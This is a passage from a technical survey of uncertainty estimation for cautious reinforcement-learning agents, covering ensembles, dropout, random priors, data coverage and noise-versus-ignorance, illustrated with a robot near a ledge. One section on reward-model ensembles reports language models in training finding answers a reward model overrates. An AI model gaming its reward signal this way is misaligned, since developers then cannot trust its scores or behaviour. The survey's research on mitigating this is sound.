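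Nikulin and colleagues repeated the experiment two years later and got the opposite result. Random network distillation separated the logged actions from the substitutes about as well as an ensemble of 25 value networks. The only relevant difference they found in the earlier team's published code was that the predicting network had two fewer layers than the random one. A network that is too small may predict badly even on familiar inputs. They couldn't confirm this explanation because the earlier paper doesn't list its final settings.

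They also advise against making the predicting network larger than the random one, at least for agents that receive measurements instead of images. They observed that a larger network sometimes predicted the random network's output well even on inputs unlike its training data. Those inputs then get a low novelty score, which makes the agent falsely confident about them.

Although the score now differed between actions, agents that used it in the simplest way still performed badly. Actions in these tasks are sets of continuous numbers, and the policy learns by following the slope of the score downhill towards familiar actions. The random network received the state and the action as one list of inputs, and in a small test problem this made the slopes irregular. In the walking tasks, training didn't lead the policy to the familiar actions even when Nikulin and colleagues removed the task's reward.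 They fixed this by using the state to rescale and shift the signals inside the random network. The resulting agent averaged 85.2 on a standard set of simulated walking and hopping tasks, the same as a leading method that needed up to 50 value networks.

A robot with only four actions could compare their four scores directly, so irregular slopes wouldn't matter. It needs a score that distinguishes an action tried 25 times from one tried thousands of times. The experiments with substitute actions don't test this, since they compare actions from the log with actions from outside it, not common actions with rare ones. *Exploration and Anti-Exploration with Distributional Random Network Distillation* (2024) presents a later method that addresses inconsistencies in the scores and adds an implicit *pseudo-count*, which approximates the number of times the agent has met similar inputs.

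### Value ensembles whose slopes align

A value ensemble can also fail to distinguish between actions. Each of its networks predicts the return from taking an action in a state, and a cautious agent uses the lowest prediction. This protects the agent only if the networks' predictions differ for unfamiliar actions.

Suppose an action is a single number, the distance the robot steps out along the ledge. The log contains only steps of zero metres, and two networks fit it perfectly by valuing those steps at 4, however their values change for longer steps. If both networks' values rise by 2 per metre, they both predict 6 for a one-metre step, and the ensemble disagreement is zero. If one network's values rise by 2 per metre and the other's fall by 2, they predict 6 and 2, and the agent uses the lower value, 2.

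To prevent such agreement, *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) introduced EDAC, which adds a term to the training objective that discourages the networks' slopes from pointing the same way. The term uses the cosine similarity between each pair of networks' slopes with respect to the action. This similarity is 1 if the slopes point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. EDAC needed up to 90% fewer networks than the plain version, which could require as many as 500.

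Separate actions, such as the robot's four, have no slopes between them, so *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) compares the networks' predicted differences in value between the logged action and each of the others. In either form, the extra term creates disagreement without adding any evidence. How much the networks disagree about an untried action depends partly on the weight the engineer gives the term, so their disagreement is not a count of the data.

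Later, Nikulin and colleagues did without the ensemble, while Chenreddy and Delage changed how the agent uses it. Taking the lowest prediction for each action separately can combine worst cases that no single network predicts together. Chenreddy and Delage's agent instead considers sets of values, one value for each action, and plans for the worst set it treats as plausible. One version fits an ellipsoid around 90% of the ensemble's predictions, and so accounts for actions whose values tend to rise and fall together.

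### Logs from policies that avoid some actions

Chenreddy and Delage tested their agents on logs with the same kind of gap as the robot's, because the policies that collected the data avoided certain actions. In one test, a machine wears out over ten states. In each state, the agent can keep it running or take a 100-point penalty to replace it and return to state 1. A risk-seeking policy replaces the machine from state 9 onwards, a risk-neutral one from state 7, and a risk-averse one from state 6. All three took random actions on 10% of steps while collecting data.

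With two actions, an avoided action is taken on 5% of visits to a state. The risk-averse policy's log therefore contains some trials of running the machine in state 6, but far fewer in later states. If running the machine always moved it on by one state, getting from state 6 to state 9 would take three random choices in a row, which has a probability of one in 8,000. In this case, poor action coverage in one state leads to poor state coverage further on, so the most careful policy collects the least data about the most worn machines.

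Chenreddy and Delage scored each learned policy on a scale where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the best possible one. With the smallest logs, the scores were:

| Test | How the agent uses the ensemble | Risk-seeking data | Risk-neutral data | Risk-averse data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine replacement | Lowest prediction for each action | 80 | 87 | 85 |
| Machine replacement | 90% ellipsoid | 88 | 91 | 90 |
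| RiverSwim | Lowest prediction for each action | 37 | 56 | 49 |
| RiverSwim | 90% ellipsoid | 66 | 62 | 52 |

RiverSwim is another small test environment. Data from risk-averse policies produced the lowest score in only one of the four rows, so risk aversion didn't consistently make the data worse. On two control tasks with continuous states, the ellipsoid agents did slightly better with risk-seeking data. Averaged over three sizes of log, they scored 95, 93 and 92 at balancing a pole with risk-seeking, risk-neutral and risk-averse data, and 103, 99 and 99 at landing a spacecraft. (Scores on these two tasks can exceed 100 because the risk-neutral policy sets the standard.)

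Log size mattered more than risk attitude. With the largest logs, every agent scored at least 96 on machine replacement and at least 99 on RiverSwim. A poor policy can still produce a good log if the log contains enough trials of better actions. The risk-seeking policy itself scored −20 on RiverSwim, worse than acting at random, but agents trained on its largest log scored 99 or 100.

These experiments don't show whether environment noise affects coverage, because Chenreddy and Delage didn't vary the randomness of the environments. They varied the risk attitude and the size of the log, and kept the proportion of random steps at 10%. Their coverage plots for the machine show visits to each state, not trials of each action. The scores are averages, so they don't show whether an agent was falsely confident about a particular avoided action.

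### The benefits of broad data

More exploration is often the best remedy for these gaps. In *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data* (Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2022), agents first explored without a task or reward. The researchers then labelled the data with rewards for a particular task and trained new agents on it offline. On this data, ordinary learning algorithms matched or outperformed the best algorithms designed for offline learning.

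A likely reason is that offline agents go wrong when they overvalue actions missing from the log, and exploration adds more of those actions to it. For the robot on the ledge, the chance that the log contains no falls is 95% if 1% of steps are random and 61% if 10% are. If every step is random, the chance is under 1%, but the robot falls about five times. A single recorded fall may still not be enough, because an ensemble that trains each network on its own random sample of the log can leave that fall out of some samples.

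Yarats and colleagues measured task performance, not safety. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) make a more direct argument about robustness in *Beyond Conservatism*, a study of agents that imitate an expert with the help of a learned model. A cautious agent that collects its own data keeps to states its model already predicts well. Once the agent is in use, noise in its actions, errors in its observations or outside disturbances can push it into states where it has hardly any data.

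They prove that data coverage limits how much a disturbance can increase the model's error. If a disturbed agent's share of time on each combination of state and action is at most κ times its normal share, its average model error is at most κ times its normal level. There is no such limit if the disturbance leads to combinations that never come up normally. For example, if a robot never takes the shortcut at the edge while collecting data, the model's error for that action has no guaranteed limit, however accurate the model is elsewhere.

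The solution uses two policies. A cautious main policy does the task, and a separate explorer collects data for 150 steps of each 500-step run. The explorer earns a bonus for reaching uncertain states from which the main policy can recover. To estimate whether it can recover, the system simulates the main policy for five steps from where the explorer ends up and checks whether its behaviour becomes expert-like again. Only the main policy is deployed. In simulated walking, navigation and manipulation tasks, this method improved both imitation and robustness.

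The recovery check makes exploration more focused, but it also steers the explorer away from states it can't recover from. The robot would learn a lot about the approach to the ledge and much less about falling. The check also relies on the learned model, which is least reliable where the explorer most needs it.

### When lower uncertainty is earned

A drop in an agent's uncertainty about an action is justified if its new data include trials of that action in similar states, or evidence about a cause that its model correctly connects to the action. An engineer can test this by deleting the 250 tries of the shortcut from the log, keeping the other 9,750 steps at the edge, and retraining the estimator. If the robot has no other evidence about the ledge, its uncertainty about the shortcut should rise sharply. If the uncertainty hardly changes, the low estimate came from the robot's familiarity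 with the edge.

In the coverage test in *SEVI*, estimated uncertainty fell as the researchers added data, which is a good example of justified confidence. The data came from a robot arm that was learning to plug in a USB connector and sometimes got stuck between two neighbouring video ports. The researchers trained their estimator on up to 200 recordings of this failure.

The estimator takes both the state and the proposed action as inputs. One of its outputs works like a count of the evidence. If it doubles and the other outputs stay the same, the estimated epistemic variance halves. The added data were all failures, so they contained the actions that got the arm stuck, and greater certainty was justified. But state coverage and action coverage rose together, so the test can't show which of them the estimator responded to. To separate the two, the researchers would have to add visits to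 the same spot in which the arm never made the dangerous move.

Filos, Vértes and colleagues (2022) give another example in *Model-Value Inconsistency as a Signal for Epistemic Uncertainty*. Their agent estimates a state's value directly and again after simulating one or more steps ahead, then uses the spread of these estimates as its measure of uncertainty. Agents trained on more levels of five video games had lower uncertainty and higher scores on unseen levels.

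This evidence is also mostly about states. In a smaller test, Filos and colleagues left one corner of a grid out of the training data, and the uncertainty was correctly higher there, but they didn't leave out an action in a familiar square. In the basic version of the method, the estimates are for the agent's own policy, so an action the policy never takes doesn't directly affect the uncertainty at that square. A robot that always avoids the shortcut could have a low uncertainty score at the edge for that reason alone.

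An agent may have enough data to know that an action is dangerous, and a filter that blocks only uncertain actions could let that action through. *SEVI* compares such a filter with one that blocks an action if either its estimated risk or its uncertainty is too high. Across the three tasks, the combined filter led to 31.1% fewer unsafe events than the filter that used uncertainty alone, and 23.5% fewer than one that used risk alone.

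## Choosing an estimator, and why ensemble members can agree about what none has seen

An estimator for the robot's shortcut should give a high number if the robot has rarely tried it. But most estimators for neural networks measure how much a prediction changes when something about the network changes, such as its starting weights or its share of the data, rather than counting tries. The number can be low because the robot has good evidence about the shortcut, or because those changes happen to have little effect on the prediction.

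### How each estimator produces its number

The ordinary ensemble described earlier is called a *deep ensemble*. Its networks have the same design and train on the same log, and differ only in their random starting weights. Their predictions differ little where the data constrain them, but also wherever the networks happen to generalize in the same way.

In a *bootstrap ensemble*, each network also gets its own *resample* of the log. The engineer draws records at random, putting each back before drawing the next, until the resample is as large as the log. The spread falls when the records resemble one another, because the networks then receive similar data.

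*Dropout* needs only one network. It switches off a random selection of units on each pass and was originally used to prevent overfitting. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) interprets dropout as approximate Bayesian inference. An engineer can therefore leave dropout on after training, run the same input many times and use the spread of the outputs as the uncertainty estimate. The spread is small when the output depends little on which units are off.

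*Randomized priors* give each member of an ensemble its own initial guess. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer, 2018) pairs each trainable network with a fixed random network and trains the first so that the sum of their outputs fits the data. The *anchored ensembles* of Pearce and colleagues instead penalize each network for moving its weights away from its own randomly drawn values. In both designs, the initial guesses strongly influence predictions where there are no data, and the spread of the members' predictions shrinks as data override those guesses.

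An *epistemic neural network* takes an extra random input, called an index, and measures uncertainty by how much the prediction changes with the index. An ordinary ensemble is a special case in which the index picks the member. Training makes the prediction less sensitive to the index on logged inputs. On other inputs, the sensitivity depends on the network's design, which is why the design often includes a fixed random prior.

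An *evidential network* gives its estimate in a single pass, and in some versions, like the one in *SEVI*, one output works like a count of the evidence. But the network predicts this count, and can overestimate it for an action missing from the log. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) notes that at least one widely used version builds the fall in uncertainty into its formula. It also cites a proof by Bengs and colleagues that minimizing a loss doesn't by itself lead a network to an accurate estimate of this kind.

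### What resampling can and can't add

Suppose again that a fall costs 1,000 points and that the shortcut causes a fall in one of every 500 tries on average. If the log contains 250 tries and no fall, no resample contains a fall either. Every member of a bootstrap ensemble can then estimate an expected loss of zero, and adding members won't help. At this fall rate, 61% of logs with 250 tries contain no fall.

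If the log contains one fall, each draw misses it with probability 249/250. The chance that all 250 draws miss it is (249/250)^250, or about 37%. In an ensemble of ten, between three and four members on average train on data without a fall.

The table compares a very large bootstrap ensemble, in which each member averages the losses in its resample, with the posterior from a uniform prior. All numbers are points, and the spreads are standard deviations.

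| Falls in 250 tries | Average loss, bootstrap | Spread, bootstrap | Average loss, posterior | Spread, posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 7.9 | 5.6 |

A single fall raises the bootstrap spread from zero to 4 points. Resampling therefore responds well to a danger, but only after it has appeared at least once.

Adding noise to the training targets, as O'Donoghue did, can make the members' predictions differ even when the log contains no fall. If each member fits its own copy of the 250 losses, with added noise that matches the 45-point standard deviation of the loss on one trip, the predictions have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. But, as before, the engineer can't get the 45-point figure from a log with no falls.

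Osband, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN*, use a form of resampling that takes less computation. Their agent has one shared network with several separate output sections, called heads, and a weighted coin flip decides whether a head trains on a given run. With a fair coin, a head misses any particular fall half the time. On 49 Atari games, however, they trained every head on all the data, because this saved computation and gave similar scores.

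"Deep Exploration via Bootstrapped DQN" suggests that the heads stayed different because they had different starting weights and trained towards different targets. It also notes that Atari games are deterministic, so each recorded transition is the only correct one. On a windy ledge, the same action can have different outcomes. In the paper's regression test with noisy data, resampling was essential for meaningful uncertainty estimates.

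### When starting weights determine the disagreement

When every member of a deep ensemble trains on the same data, their disagreement comes mainly from their different starting weights. Young shows why this is a poor measure of ignorance, using an example much like the loose stones on the ledge. All the training data come from one place, where outcomes are fair coin flips. Somewhere else, the outcome depends on a hidden fact. The agent would learn nothing about that fact from a million more flips, but could settle it with a single observation in the other place.

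Ensemble disagreement can miss this ignorance. If the networks train on many related problems until each makes the best possible prediction, they all give the unknown outcome a probability of 50%. Their disagreement is then zero, although the agent knows nothing about the hidden fact. In Young's experiments, the ensemble's estimate of epistemic uncertainty fell by three orders of magnitude while the true value stayed constant.

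The opposite case is a set of linear models that all fit the same log perfectly. Training changes only the combinations of weights that affect predictions on the log. Suppose one weight matters only for the shortcut, which the robot has never tried. That weight keeps its starting value in every model. If the starting values have a standard deviation of 0.1, so do the predictions for the shortcut. If the engineer uses a standard deviation of 1 instead, the models disagree ten times as much, with the same data.

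An ensemble can therefore disagree about an action because it is untried, as it should, but the size of the disagreement is arbitrary. A rule that deducts λ times the disagreement works only if the engineer sets λ to suit the starting weights. Practical networks lie between these two cases, and we can't tell from Young's proofs how much the members of a particular ensemble will disagree.

### Giving every member a different guess

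Osband and colleagues (2018) point out that if an exploring agent has never found a reward, a bootstrap ensemble may learn to predict zero everywhere, which gives the agent no incentive to try anything new. Similarly, an ensemble trained on a log without falls may predict zero falls everywhere, so a cautious agent that relies on it has no reason to hold back.

Their fixed random networks make this agreement less likely. They tested three kinds of ensemble, each with 20 members, on grids where the agent had to move right at every step to reach a reward. One had no prior, one had a penalty for moving the weights away from their starting values, and one had fixed random networks. Only the last could handle large grids, and it was also the only one that ever earned a positive reward on a task where the agent had to swing a hanging pole upright.

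The weight penalty, which resembles anchoring, gave little or no benefit in these tests. The researchers suggest that it has too little effect on a large network's outputs. Pearce and colleagues later found that anchored ensembles outperformed standard ones and were competitive with other approximate Bayesian methods. Their tests included regression and classification as well as reinforcement learning, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

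A random prior helps less with the shortcut, which the robot has tried 250 times without falling, than with an action it has never tried. With enough capacity and training, each pair of networks fits the logged outcomes whatever its initial guess, so the members agree about the shortcut unless the engineer also adds noise to the targets. The prior's scale also matters, because the members disagree very little if the random networks' outputs are very small.

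### Dropout and repeated data

Dropout has a different weakness. Osband and colleagues (2018) prove that, at a fixed dropout rate, its spread is the same whether the log contains each record once or a thousand times.

With dropout, the spread of a model's outputs can fail to reflect how much data it has seen. Suppose a model has one weight, the average reward is 4, and dropout switches the weight off on 10% of passes. Training sets the weight so that the model outputs 4 when the weight is on, and the model outputs 0 when the weight is off. The standard deviation of the outputs is 1.2, whether the robot has taken four walks or four million. If the model instead predicts a fall rate, and the log contains no falls, it outputs 0 on every pass, so the spread is zero even after a single try.

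The same paper cites a 2016 note by Osband, *Risk versus Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, to support its claim that dropout can approximate a posterior badly. "Risk" here means aleatoric uncertainty. A spread that stays at 1.2 no matter how much data the agent collects behaves more like an estimate of risk, and a caution rule that uses it as a measure of ignorance can make the agent too cautious or not cautious enough.

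In another 2016 experiment, Osband, Blundell and colleagues found that dropout gave uncertainty estimates that were too low. They trained networks on twenty noisy points, with no data between 0.6 and 0.8 on the input scale. The dropout network's uncertainty fell almost to zero near the data, and its average prediction inside the gap went far outside the range of the recorded values. They found the estimates from 50 bootstrap networks more reasonable. They also explain that a large enough network trained for long enough may fit every point under dropout, including the outliers, so that the passes all agree.

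Later work limits this criticism but doesn't remove it. One improved version of dropout learns the dropout rate from the data, but Osband and colleagues (2018) say there is no guarantee of how quickly or closely it approaches the exact posterior. The proof about repeated data also assumes a fixed regularization strength, but Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) note in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* that the Bayesian interpretation of dropout requires weaker regularization as the dataset grows.

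### Too little uncertainty between familiar cases

A rarely tried action may lie between two familiar ones. Suppose the robot has often taken small and large steps along a safe path, but never medium ones. Its uncertainty should be higher for medium steps, since it has no data on them.

Foong and colleagues prove that, in a network with one hidden layer and a common type of unit, two estimators can't always show high uncertainty between points where their uncertainty is low. With dropout, the variance between two points can't exceed the larger of the variances at those points. If the variance is 0.01 for small steps and 0.02 for large ones, it is at most 0.02 for every step in between. The other estimator, a *mean-field* method, gives every weight its own independent bell curve. Its limit on certain lines is the sum of the two variances, here 0.03. More training can't remove these limits,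 because they hold for every setting of the weights.

An exact posterior doesn't have this problem. In a test with two clusters of data, accurate methods that take a lot of computation gave clearly higher uncertainty between the clusters. The uncertainty estimates from dropout and mean-field methods were about as low there as at the data.

Training didn't find the right pattern of uncertainty even in deeper networks, although in theory networks with at least two hidden layers can represent almost any pattern. With one to four hidden layers, both methods' standard deviations were often about ten times too small between the clusters. Even when the researchers started a network from a good solution, further training removed the extra uncertainty in the gap.

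They also tested whether this matters for decisions, using data on ship engines with 14 inputs. Each model started with five labelled records, then chose the record with the highest predicted variance 50 times. The table shows the final errors, on a scale where always predicting the average gives an error of about 1. The first row shows the result for exact inference in an infinitely wide network.

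| Method | One hidden layer, chosen by uncertainty | One hidden layer, chosen at random | Four hidden layers, chosen by uncertainty | Four hidden layers, chosen at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact inference | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.16 |
| Mean-field | 0.94 | 0.15 | 0.31 | 0.32 |
| Dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer, choosing records by approximate uncertainty was far worse than choosing at random, because both approximation methods missed whole clusters of data. With four hidden layers, choosing by uncertainty instead of at random made little difference. A cautious robot could similarly be too confident about medium steps because it has data on both small and large ones.

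Farquhar and colleagues argued in 2020 that the mean-field method becomes less restrictive in deeper networks. Foong and colleagues replied that Farquhar's group had measured classification performance and compared distributions over weights, while they themselves had compared uncertainty in the predictions. Mean-field networks might therefore classify images well and still underestimate uncertainty for inputs that fall between training examples.

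### Shared targets

Reinforcement learning can also cause ensemble members to share mistakes through the way it trains them. A value network learns by fitting a *target*, which is the reward plus the predicted value of the next state. Many agents calculate one cautious target from the whole ensemble and train every member on it. Suppose four networks value the next state at 2, 4, 6 and 8. If each network fits a target based on its own prediction, they continue to disagree about the value of the logged action, whereas a shared target trains all four to predict the same number.

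*Why So Pessimistic?* (Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum, 2022) shows that the penalty inside a shared target can turn into a bonus. When training changes a network's prediction for one input, its predictions for other inputs can move in the same or the opposite direction, so the errors combine with weights that may be positive or negative.

Suppose two unrelated errors have standard deviations of 1 and 3 points and combine with weights of 1 and −0.5. With a shared target, the agent combines the standard deviations themselves, which gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. Deducting this negative penalty adds half a point to the value. With independent targets, the errors combine inside each network before the agent measures the spread. The spread is then about 1.8 points, and it can never be negative.

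Of 1,000 random simulations with small linear models, 221 produced a bonus for at least one state and action. The researchers designed the simulations to show that the problem could occur, so the 22% rate is not an estimate of how many real agents have it.

They then compared agents whose code differed by two lines. On difficult mazes, agents with shared targets failed completely, while agents with independent targets beat the best earlier results. With 64 networks, the independent agent scored 73 and 71 on the two largest mazes, compared with 40 and 48 for a leading earlier method. With four networks, it scored 47 and 58.

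Shared targets did less harm on easier walking and running tasks. With four networks, an agent that used the lowest value as the shared target performed as well as one with independent targets. Increasing the ensemble to 64 networks significantly lowered its performance on 7 of 12 datasets. Ghasemipour and colleagues also list EDAC, the method that forces value networks to disagree, among the methods with shared targets.

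Independent targets still couldn't replace missing data. The researchers also needed an extra penalty on actions outside the log when the log contained only a narrow range of behaviour, such as an expert's, or when small deviations could have large consequences. They explain that an ensemble can't make accurate predictions about poor actions if the log contains no examples of them. The robot's log has this gap if the robot has always avoided the shortcut.

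### Disagreement in larger networks

Averaging can also reduce disagreement in an ensemble. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, divides a large ensemble into groups, averages the predictions within each group, and measures how much the averages disagree. If single networks' predictions have a standard deviation of 6 points, the standard deviation falls to 2 points for averages of nine independent networks and 1 point for averages of 36. The groups agree more closely even though the agent hasn't learned anything new.

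Kirsch observed this with 24 image classifiers trained on everyday objects and tested on photographs of house numbers. As the groups of classifiers grew, they disagreed less about the house numbers, and their disagreement gradually became worse at distinguishing unfamiliar photographs from familiar ones.

Averaging ensembles this way is optional, but a similar effect may occur inside a single wide network, because its output combines many internal parts. Fellaji and Pennerath reported in 2024 that disagreement fell as simple networks grew, which they called the "epistemic uncertainty hole". Kirsch reproduced the effect with ensembles of ten networks trained on handwritten digits. As the networks became wider, their accuracy stayed about the same, but they disagreed less about the digits and about images of clothing and house numbers, which they had not been trained on.

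However, the wider networks became slightly better at telling clothing from digits. Kirsch reports that Fellaji and Pennerath found a marked deterioration with colour photographs but not with digits. So an estimator can rank inputs correctly even when its uncertainty estimates fall too low. Suppose a filter blocks actions with uncertainty above 2, and the estimates are 1 for familiar actions and 4 for unfamiliar ones. If a wider network lowers them to 0.3 and 1.5, the order is still right, but the filter no longer blocks anything.

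It isn't clear that averaging inside the networks causes the fall. Kirsch offers this as a hypothesis and links it to a theory in which infinitely wide networks all converge to the same function, whatever their starting weights. But Ghasemipour and colleagues use the same body of theory, and their formula for infinitely wide networks includes disagreement from the networks' initial predictions. That disagreement vanishes if the initial predictions are all zero, so width may matter less than how the engineer sets the starting weights.

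Kirsch also recovered much of the lost disagreement by treating ten overlapping parts of a single wide network as an ensemble. But the procedure for selecting the parts rewarded differences between them, so the recovered disagreement depended partly on how they were selected. A simpler way of extracting ensembles from larger image models had mixed results.

Disagreement can fall in larger models because they have learned more, so less disagreement doesn't necessarily mean false confidence. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) separates the part of epistemic uncertainty that appears as disagreement from the part that stays hidden. Disagreement fell slowly as models grew, by about 17% to 37% for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters. The hidden part fell faster, so disagreement captured a larger share of the epistemic uncertainty in bigger models. This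 result is more hopeful than those of the experiments with digits, but it concerns predicting text, not the consequences of rare actions.

### Reward models that share errors

Ensembles of *reward models* have the same problem. A reward model predicts how highly people would rate an answer, and developers use its scores to train language models. Like a planner with a faulty model of the ledge, a language model in training can find answers that the reward model overrates. Developers can score each answer with several reward models and use a cautious combination, such as the lowest score.

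In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that such ensembles reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it, because the members shared some errors. If every reward model overrates the same kind of answer, even the lowest score is too high. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately (pretraining is the long first stage of training on general text) did better than ensembles whose members differed only in the later fine-tuning. This fits the pattern in the value networks, where separating more of the training made the members' disagreement more useful.

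The 2026 scaling result gives some reason to expect disagreement to be more informative in larger language models. But it doesn't cover reward models, or training designed to find answers they overrate.

### Whether noisy inputs make members agree

Environment noise could increase false agreement by making the networks smoother. Christopher Bishop showed in 1995 that adding a little noise to a network's inputs during training works much like penalizing steep slopes. If the noise has variance η², the average squared error rises by about η² times the squared slope.

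The two value networks in the earlier example had learned only that steps of zero metres are worth 4 points, and their opposite slopes gave predictions of 6 and 2 for a one-metre step. If a noisy sensor records some of the zero steps as a few centimetres forwards or backwards, the value is still 4 each time, so training flattens both slopes. Both networks then predict 4 for a one-metre step, and their disagreement disappears even though the robot has never taken a step that long.

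This is an inference from Bishop's result, and nobody seems to have tested it directly in a cautious agent. It also depends on the kind of noise. Bishop's result applies when the recorded input changes but the outcome belongs to the original input. But if wind moves the robot a few centimetres and the log records the true distance, the outcomes contain evidence about the real slope. The penalty also acts mainly near the data, so a flexible network can still predict almost anything a metre away from it.

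The nearest experimental evidence comes from *graph neural networks*, which repeatedly combine information from neighbouring points, such as sensors on connected roads. This tends to smooth their predictions. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) found that separately trained networks made very similar predictions, and they derived a limit on the disagreement that depends on the smoothing. On three classification datasets, an ensemble of five made the correct answers less than 1% more likely than a single network did. On three regression datasets, the gain was typically about 5%, and 14% at best, compared with about 20% in well-known image tests. Using ten networks instead of five gave almost the same results.

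On a road-traffic dataset, the ensemble's uncertainty was low almost everywhere, and sometimes higher at sensors with training data than at those without. The ensemble scored worse than a constant prediction on a test that penalizes misplaced confidence. A Gaussian process that also assumes neighbouring roads have similar speeds scored best, and its uncertainty rose away from the data, as it should. A model can therefore assume smoothness without being falsely confident. An ensemble becomes falsely confident when it contains too few of the smooth functions that could fit the data.

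### What to expect for a rarely tried action

The remedies require either more computing time or an extra assumption. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' tests, four separate networks trained at about two-thirds the speed of a single network, and 64 at about one-ninth. A shared network with 64 output heads was almost as fast as a single network, but it failed on the hard mazes for most settings, as did other substitutes that saved computation. Random priors and methods that force members to disagree need less computation if the ensemble is small, but the engineer has to choose how strong to make them, and that choice affects the uncertainty estimate.

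| Estimator | After 250 tries without a fall | If the robot has never tried the action |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | Members may all predict no falls | Disagreement depends on starting weights and how the networks generalize |
| Bootstrap ensemble | Resampling adds no disagreement until a fall appears | Resampling adds no evidence about the action |
| Dropout | Spread doesn't reliably reflect the number of tries | Spread can be too low, especially between familiar actions |
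| Random or anchored priors | Members may agree unless the targets include enough noise | Members are more likely to disagree, by an amount that depends on the prior |
| Epistemic neural network | Depends on its training noise and prior | Depends mainly on its prior |
| Evidential network | Evidence count can rise correctly but doesn't rule out rare falls | Evidence count can be wrongly high |

For an action the robot has never tried, separate value networks with independent targets and fixed random priors seem most promising. But the evidence for the priors comes from exploring agents, and the evidence for independent targets from task scores. For the shortcut with 250 safe tries, the engineer also needs an explicit assumption about rare losses, such as the uniform prior on the fall rate that kept the robot off the ledge earlier.

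## Separating noise from ignorance

If a robot's estimator classifies uncertainty caused by wind as a lack of knowledge, the robot will avoid a ledge it knows well. If the estimator makes the opposite error, the robot will walk out along a ledge it hardly knows when its caution rule uses only epistemic uncertainty.

Researchers who built exploring agents wanted to separate noise from ignorance because agents that mistook noise for ignorance explored badly. Mistaking ignorance for noise is more dangerous for a cautious agent, and some of the remedies developed for exploration make that mistake more likely.

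### The noisy TV

Many exploring agents predict their next observation and earn a bonus for prediction error. The bonus draws them to unfamiliar places until they learn to predict what they observe there. But an agent that finds a television showing random static may watch it forever, because it can never learn to predict the next frame. Jürgen Schmidhuber described this weakness in 1991, and researchers call it the *noisy TV problem*.

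Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, added noisy TVs to several test environments. In a grid of connected rooms, one otherwise useless action replaced about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers. Agents with a plain prediction-error bonus then explored far fewer squares, as did agents that used random network distillation, a method many researchers had thought immune to such noise. Agents that sought out ensemble disagreement coped well with the noise.

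In the video games *Mario* and *Space Invaders*, the television showed random photographs, and it trapped the ensemble agents too. In *Mario*, the ensembles did even worse with random static. Mavor-Parker and colleagues suggest that ensembles fail when the trap contains very many new observations. They also point to a trap that was already part of the game *Bank Heist*, where the banks move at random whenever the player leaves the maze. One curious agent kept leaving and re-entering the maze while dropping dynamite.

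In theory, noise shouldn't trap an agent that explores using an ensemble of models. In *Model-Based Active Exploration*, Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2019) built an agent that plans how to reach transitions for which its models' predictions differ. They argue that noise makes all the models' predictions uncertain in the same way, so the predictions don't conflict. On a chain of 50 states, the agent tried every transition within about 15 episodes, while two other exploration methods had tried only 40% after 60 episodes. When the state at one end was turned into a random trap, the agent explored more slowly but still covered the chain.

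One possible reason is that the probabilities of random outcomes take longer to learn than an outcome that always happens. Suppose a state sends the agent left or right with equal probability, and each model estimates that probability from its own 10 records. The estimates will have a standard deviation of about 16 percentage points, which falls to 1.6 points with 1,000 records. When records are few, the models' disagreement correctly reflects that the agent doesn't yet know the odds. An explorer wastes time on this kind of ignorance, but a cautious robot should take it seriously if one of the two outcomes is a fall.

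### A network that predicts its own errors

The usual way to estimate noise is to give a network two outputs, a mean μ and a variance v. Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal made this approach popular in 2017. For each record with outcome y, training tries to minimize

(y − μ)² / 2v + ½ log v

The first term penalizes a wrong prediction less if the network also predicted a large variance. The second penalizes large variances, so the network can't just predict them everywhere. If the same input occurs many times with different outcomes, the total is lowest when μ is the average outcome and v is the average squared distance from it, so the network can learn v without anyone labeling which records are noisy.

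The *aleatoric mapping agents* of Mavor-Parker and colleagues use this network to avoid getting stuck at the television. Their bonus is the squared prediction error minus a multiple of v. Suppose that multiple is 1 and a pixel of static has a variance of 1. Once the network has learned this variance, the squared error averages 1 and v is 1, so the bonus averages zero and the agent moves on. In the connected rooms, these agents explored almost as well with the television as without it, and they were the only ones to avoid the trap in *Mario* with both photographs and static.

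How well the subtraction works depends on the predicted variance. In the connected rooms, the researchers multiplied the log term by 0.1 because the network otherwise tended not to predict noise. In theory, the total is then lowest when v is ten times the average squared error. They also kept the bonus from going below zero. In one set of tests with the television available, the agent found 92 new states with a multiplier of 0.1 and 5 with a multiplier of 1.

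A setting that exaggerates noise does little harm to an explorer, which only stops exploring some things too early. But if an engineer used the same quantity, error minus predicted noise, to stop a robot from taking uncertain actions, exaggerated noise would make the robot falsely confident. Mavor-Parker and colleagues warn that the method may not remove exactly the part of the error that comes from noise, and that its noise estimates may be unreliable far from the training data.

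### A rare disaster

Even a perfect estimate of the variance can hide a danger. Suppose an action earns 1 point with probability 0.99 and loses 100 points with probability 0.01. Its average is −0.01 and its standard deviation is about 10. With enough data, the two-output network will learn both numbers. But its training formula treats outcomes as following a bell curve, on which a loss of 100 points is about ten standard deviations below the average.

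| Event | True probability | Probability on the bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Losing more than 10 points | 1% | 16% |
| Losing more than 50 points | 1% | about 1 in 3 million |
| Losing 100 points or more | 1% | about 1 in 10²³ |

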